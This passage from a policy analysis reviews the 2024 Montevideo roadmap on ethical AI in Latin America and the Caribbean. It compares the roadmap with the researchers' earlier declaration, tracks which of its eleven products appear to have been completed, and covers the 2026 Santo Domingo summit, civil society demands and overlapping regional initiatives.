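**Sovereignty**, which was absent from the Santiago Declaration, returned in the preamble, where the ministers said the roadmap would strengthen "digital sovereignty". They used the term only once. They meant the region's sovereignty, whereas the researchers had written about the sovereignty of individual countries, and neither group defined the idea. The researchers had tied sovereignty to training people to the highest level, but the roadmap has no programme for advanced researchers. It offers basic AI literacy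 and workshops for officials. Its most relevant product is the study of computing capacity, which could help countries decide whether to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. The governments did not plan to build a regional AI model, although Álvaro Soto of Chile's national AI centre was due to present work towards one at the summit.

The title of the second area includes **work**, but both of its products concern skills. The governments cited a 2020 OECD estimate that automation threatened more than 25% of jobs in the region, compared with an average of 14% across OECD members. The estimate does not count new jobs that AI might create, and it predates today's generative AI. Despite citing this high figure, the governments offered no plan for people who lose their jobs, and nothing on unemployment protection, working conditions or how employers should share gains in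 productivity. They had promised in Santiago to monitor AI's effects on workers, but did not make this one of the products.

The roadmap does not include a power to suspend dangerous systems or the researchers' proposal to classify systems by risk. Governments did write that regulation is essential to prevent harm, and the method for designing rules could include both ideas, though readers in 2024 could not know whether it would.

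**Participation** is more prominent in the roadmap but remains under government control. The researchers had wanted Latin Americans to take part in developing AI. The governments went further in one respect, as they wanted vulnerable groups to participate in many roles and at every stage of a system's life. But they did not reserve seats for these groups in the Working Group, and outsiders were to participate in the roadmap "under the leadership of national governments". Smart (2025) counts participatory governance among the main gaps in AI governance, along with environmental justice. Consultation can fill part of the participation gap if officials are willing to change a product in response.

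The governments' plan improves on the researchers' declaration most clearly in its treatment of the environment. The researchers had asked designers to keep AI's environmental impact small. A regional study of water, power and emissions would give governments some of the evidence they need to decide how small that impact should be.

### Is the plan too modest?

The best argument for the plan is that many governments were not ready to do much more. Muñoz, a former chief information officer of the Colombian government, favours gradual and adaptive approaches to AI. He cites a regional index that puts Chile, Brazil and Uruguay well ahead of countries such as Honduras, El Salvador and Paraguay. He adds that a risk-based law needs specialists and money for evaluations, which are both scarce. A common method or study could help the weaker administrations without holding back the stronger ones.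 Muñoz thought the roadmap covered both risks and opportunities comprehensively and expected the half-yearly reviews to allow adjustments.

Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* argues more broadly that countries should work together while they develop separate policies. This argument supports the summits and the Working Group, but it does not show that these eleven products were the right ones.

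But Muñoz also describes the region's initiatives as mainly declaratory and non-binding, and contrasts its lack of specialised supervisory bodies with the European Union's arrangements under its AI Act. The roadmap would give governments a method for supervising compliance but would not create a body to do it.

González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) object in *Gobernanza global de la IA* that voluntary texts such as the OECD's AI principles can present human rights protections as optional when states already have legal duties to uphold them. This objection applies less strongly to Montevideo, because the governments wrote in the roadmap that AI regulation must be fully compatible with international human rights law. Still, a person harmed by a biased police system would gain no new way to complain.

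Delay could also do harm. González Mama and colleagues expect the first binding laws to shape later ones, and they cite an estimate that Latin America has contributed only 5% of the world's AI norms. Legislators who need a model before the regional studies are ready may well turn to Europe's. Muñoz saw the AI Act's influence in a Brazilian bill and found similar risk categories in bills in Argentina and Chile. If parliaments copy foreign rules while ministers commission studies of local needs, the studies may arrive too late to affect the main choices.

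The products are modest, but a study can be useful without binding anyone. The vagueness about who was responsible for them is harder to defend, because somebody has to pay for the work and finish it. The governments set fairly clear targets, with eleven named products and a deadline for ten of them, but they named no lead country for any product and left the detailed timetable for later.

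## What has been done since the 2024 summit?

Governments held a third summit in June 2026 and approved a second roadmap. It is hard to tell how many of the eleven products in the 2024 roadmap they finished. Ministers praised the results in general terms, but no completed study or guide appears in the main public accounts of the summit.

### The eleven products

The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a summary of the text ministers adopted, gives the fullest account of how they judged the first roadmap. Ministers valued the roadmap's outcomes and noted that it had enabled progress on regional instruments for governing AI. The OECD doesn't name these instruments, which could be finished methods, drafts or committees. Ministers also presented the new roadmap as a move from planning to active implementation, although they had given themselves 12 months to implement the first one. This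 suggests that they came to see much of the first round as preparation.

The table gives what is publicly known about each product. "Unknown" means that neither the OECD nor SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), a news report on the summit, shows whether governments completed the product, though they may well have. The last column lists items on similar subjects from the new roadmap, which may include others that the two accounts leave out.

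| Product in the 2024 roadmap | Status by late 2026 | Related item in the 2026–2027 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Map of AI rules and governance | No public trace found | None named |
| Method for drafting rules, with annual progress reports | No public trace found | None named |
| Subgroup on disinformation | Unknown | Group of specialists and a response playbook |
| AI literacy framework | Unknown | Open course on AI skills |
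| Workshops for leaders | Unknown | None named |
| Forum and guide on women in AI | Unknown | Training on gender in public policy |
| Study of racism in public security | Unknown | None named |
| Guide on disasters and the environment | Unknown | None named |
| Study of AI's environmental risks | Unknown | None named |
| Study of demand for high-performance computing | Unknown | Studies and workshops on infrastructure |
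| Recommendations on data governance | Unknown; governments had allowed more than 12 months | Regional data infrastructure standard |

The last column shows that governments returned to disinformation. They may have done so because the subgroup did useful work and they wanted more of it, or because the subgroup never really started work.

A search for the map of AI rules or the drafting method finds work by other organisations but nothing published by the Working Group. Officials may have written both and circulated them privately. The Inter-American Development Bank's *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* gives member countries a neutral basis for comparing regulatory options. Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a project at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, keeps a database of AI regulation across the region. Neither is one of the roadmap's products, but a ministry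 that needed a map of existing rules in 2026 could have started with the university's database.

Progress is more visible on the RAM, UNESCO's readiness assessment, which the annual reports were meant to track. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper by civil society and academic bodies, cites a count by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. In that count, eight countries or territories in the region, including Peru and Antigua and Barbuda, had published their assessments since April 2025, and six others had already completed theirs. The total of 14 is fewer than half of the countries that the ministers had hoped to cover. The roadmap probably explains only part of this progress. Thirteen countries in the region had already used the method by November 2024, so most of the eight had probably started before the roadmap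 could have had any effect.

The Working Group's own reviews would settle many of these questions. If officials kept to the six-monthly schedule, they had held three reviews by the Santo Domingo summit. In the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), they promised to present the results at the summits and publicize the work, but not to publish the reviews. They also promised to post national AI policies in UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a public website. An outsider can therefore find out what a country has adopted more easily than what the Working Group has produced.

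### Uruguay in the chair

Some evidence about Uruguay's leadership comes from travel authorisations. In June 2025 the Presidencia de Uruguay (2025) sent Daniel Mordecki, by then AGESIC's executive director, and Virginia Pardo to UNESCO's global forum on the ethics of AI in Bangkok. Officials justified the trip partly by Uruguay's role as chair of the Working Group, and they wanted to keep presenting the country as a regional reference point. Pardo had described much the same ambition in 2023, before the Working Group existed.

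A year later the Presidencia de Uruguay (2026) authorised Pardo to travel to Santo Domingo to take part in approving the new roadmap and handing the chair to the Dominican Republic. These papers confirm that Uruguay held the chair for the whole period and used it in its diplomacy. They do not show how often the Working Group met or whether it wrote the terms of reference that ministers had requested.

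The summit was late; an annual schedule would have put it in October 2025. The Uruguayan authorisation, the OECD's summary and SciDev.Net's report give no reason for the delay. The Dominican government's technology office organised the meeting with UNESCO and CAF, so Uruguay may have had little control over the date. The first roadmap covered 12 months and had expired about eight months before the summit. Unless the Working Group extended it, the region had no current plan for most of that time.

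### What Santo Domingo kept and added

Much of the Santo Domingo Declaration repeats Montevideo. According to the OECD, the governments kept all five areas and again gave themselves 12 months, which would end around June 2027. They confirmed the Working Group as a permanent body and promised annual summits, both of which they had already decided in 2024. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) describes the outcome as a further step, with concrete priorities and stronger arrangements for cooperation. This describes the plan fairly, but UNESCO supports the process and has an interest in presenting it well.

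The additions are more practical. The main one is a Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and AI, which will monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. In 2024, governments planned a subgroup of national institutions, but SciDev.Net reports that the new group will bring together technical specialists, academics and people from international organisations.

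The group will have a rapid-response playbook, a set of steps to follow when an incident occurs. If a faked recording of a candidate spread in Honduras two days before an election, the playbook might set out whom the electoral authority should call, how to have the recording examined and how to publish a correction. The specialists could check whether the same recording was circulating in Guatemala.

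Governments could also misuse such a system. Participants at a regional dialogue in Montevideo in November 2025 warned that governments could use the fight against fake news as cover for censorship or undue state control, according to *Los retos de la gobernanza digital en América Latina y el Caribe*, by the United Nations Development Programme (PNUD in Spanish) and CAF. Outside specialists may make this less likely, but that depends largely on who appoints them and whether they can publish findings that embarrass a government.

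The OECD and SciDev.Net describe the training in the new roadmap differently. The OECD lists an open online course on bringing gender into AI work, while SciDev.Net describes an open course on AI skills and separate training on gender in public policy. The two open courses may be the same one. The OECD also lists a regional data infrastructure standard and work on data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out uses of data. If governments adopt the standard and their privacy laws allow the exchange, it could let a hospital in Paraguay and a university in Peru combine records for research without rebuilding their systems.

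### Sovereignty, work and red lines

Federico Lecumberry, who signed the 2023 researchers' declaration and sits on Khipu's steering committee, welcomed the new roadmap's focus on disinformation. He told SciDev.Net that regional agreements are fundamental because AI is a geopolitical issue. But he objected that the Santo Domingo agreement does not include the word "sovereignty". To him, sovereignty implies using knowledge that people in the region generate for the region.

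The ministers included "digital sovereignty" in Montevideo in 2024 but, by Lecumberry's account, have since dropped it. The loss is probably smaller than it sounds, because the 2024 roadmap did little to put the idea into practice. A shared data standard could do more for the region's independence than another mention in a preamble. Even so, critics will find it harder to hold governments to the goal, or to ask for a plan to achieve it, if ministers no longer state it.

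Luciana Benotti was more worried about the technology itself. She said that there is no mathematical way to tell whether information produced by generative AI models is true or false, and that nobody working in AI knows how to solve this. She thought that schools and newsrooms that adopt the tools carelessly could make thinking more uniform, erase regional historical memory and lend support to falsehoods. Her argument is a good reason not to expect the specialists to develop a tool that detects falsehoods automatically, but it is a weaker objection to the playbook, since an electoral authority can establish that a candidate never gave a speech by checking where the candidate was that day.

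Benotti also said that AI is worsening the exploitation of workers. She pointed to technology graduates who struggle to find junior jobs and experienced staff under pressure to produce more, and said regional coordination on this was very necessary. The published accounts of the new roadmap mention courses and training but no measure on working conditions, and the 2024 roadmap had none either.

Neither Lecumberry nor Benotti attended the summit. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America from Montevideo, spoke for an organisation that helped to run it. She wanted the roadmap to be ambitious and operational, and said the most important measure for UNESCO is how many countries turn the commitments into concrete public policies, rather than how many documents they produce. By that standard, governments could have finished all eleven products from 2024 and still have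 failed. The test is good but difficult to apply, because national policies usually have several causes and UNESCO itself advises the governments that write them.

Globethics' position paper, *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), is bolder than either roadmap. Globethics, an ethics organisation with a regional centre in Argentina, gathered contributions from 30 civil society and academic bodies, and 18 are listed as endorsing the final version. According to the paper, the organisers held a preparatory meeting online on 19 June and a side event in Santo Domingo with UNESCO, supported by the Dominican technology office. They wrote it mainly for a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, so it is not a review of the ministers' work, but it counts the regional roadmap and declarations among Latin America's strengths.

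Its demands nevertheless show how far the ministers' positions are from those of many of these groups. The signatories want international cooperation to aim at technological sovereignty, through shared computing, independent auditing, training that keeps talent in the region and wider use of the RAM. They ask for decent working conditions for people who label data and moderate content. They also want a binding international instrument with a monitoring body, and authorities that can suspend or withdraw systems that violate rights. The researchers had raised several of these points in 2023.

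On policing, the organisations want governments to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as facial recognition in a crowd, with no exceptions. They also want to ban predictive policing based on profiling. The 2024 roadmap instead proposed a study of bias in public security. The difference matters for the countries leading the Working Group, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, because the Center for AI and Digital Policy had raised concerns about facial recognition in both. Under a total ban, police could not use remote biometric identification even to find a kidnapped child. The signatories accept this because they think the practice is harmful in itself and no safeguard can change that.

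The organisations also propose a follow-up mechanism, led by civil society and academia in collaboration with states, with public indicators and reports to the next ministerial summit. This would address the main difficulty with the first roadmap, that outsiders cannot tell what happened to it. *De la Red a los algoritmos*, from LACNIC, the body that manages internet addresses in the region, finds that states and businesses dominate regional AI processes generally, and that people who respond to a consultation similarly cannot trace what became of their comments.

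### Citation and influence in national policy

Uruguay's national strategy is the clearest case of a policy document that cites both Montevideo declarations. The *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024*, which runs to 2030, lists the researchers' declaration among the milestones of 2023 and mentions its call for sovereignty. It also records the 2024 ministers' declaration, the roadmap and Uruguay's commitment to lead the work on it.

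The 2024 summit is unlikely to have shaped much of the strategy, given the dates. AGESIC began the revision in June 2023, and a law of November 2023 instructed it to design a national strategy for the public and private sectors. It sent parliament recommendations on regulating AI in June 2024, four months before the summit. More than 300 people contributed to the strategy. AGESIC, CAF and UNESCO worked on the strategy and the summit at the same time, so similarities between the two are to be expected. The researchers' text is older and could have had more influence, but the strategy mentions it as background and does not attribute any particular measure to it.

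Similar policies elsewhere do not necessarily show influence. A Costa Rican bill, number 24.484, would put strict controls on high-risk AI systems and lighter duties on the rest. This resembles the researchers' proposal to classify systems by risk, but legislators could equally have taken the idea from the European Union's AI Act. El Salvador has created a national AI agency with its own budget. In March 2026, a Salvadoran deputy presented the agency to other legislators as proof that digital governance needs institutions and money as well as laws. The summary of his remarks does not connect the agency with the ministerial summits. Better evidence of influence would be a minister's statement that her bill follows the Working Group's method, or a draft that changed after the Working Group commented on it.

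### Several roadmaps at once

The ministers had asked the Working Group not to duplicate the work of other regional networks, but several now work on similar topics. In November 2024, a month after the Montevideo summit, governments approved a new regional digital agenda, eLAC 2026. It has 38 strategic objectives and four working groups, one of them on AI (CEPAL, 2026). A ministry can therefore send officials to two regional groups on AI, each with its own secretariat.

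Two more meetings took place a year later. PNUD and CAF brought together 35 people from nine countries for the dialogue in Montevideo on 26–28 November 2025. They found that the region has many strategies, roadmaps and declarations but few operative rules and, above all, too little capacity to carry them out. They then drew up a roadmap. Costa Rica's science ministry and the IDB organised the second meeting, in San José on 4 and 5 December. The IDB wanted participants to define a common roadmap for adopting AI ethically and safely, and announced another dialogue for 2026.

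The San José meeting concentrated on AI in public administration, while the Montevideo dialogue covered digital governance more broadly, including cybersecurity and violence against women in politics. Some overlap is useful, because having many of the same institutions at both makes informal coordination easier. Uruguay's presidency sent Mordecki to San José (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2025), and CAF co-organised the November dialogue while supporting the Working Group.

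But it is unclear whether anyone has divided the work between these bodies. Uruguay can spare staff for several meetings more easily than a small Caribbean government, whose one or two AI specialists may also have a law to draft. The Globethics paper recommends aligning regional projects on computing, data and training with eLAC, to avoid duplication and to keep the work going when outside funding ends. The risk of losing outside funding is especially relevant to the ministers' roadmaps, which depend on UNESCO and CAF.

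### Montevideo after the ministers

On 24 March 2026, parliamentarians from nine countries met in Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies and issued another Montevideo declaration. The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF) gives the text in *4ª Cumbre Parlamentaria Regional sobre el Futuro de la Gobernanza Digital* (2026). The parliamentarians set up a new platform where legislators can compare digital laws, learn about new technologies and prepare for global debates. AI is one subject among several. They promised to work with existing networks and avoid duplication, but did not mention the ministerial summits or their roadmap. A link would have been useful, because the Working Group can design a method for drafting AI laws but only parliaments can pass them.

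Uruguay has also set up a national Business Council for the Ethics of AI, the first in Latin America according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council*. The country's chamber of information technology companies leads it, with UNESCO's backing. For 2026, its members planned to bring ethical practices into business operations and strengthen technical skills. The council connects companies with universities and public authorities, but Digital Watch doesn't mention any power to inspect or penalise companies. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether members change how they build or buy AI systems and let others check that they have.
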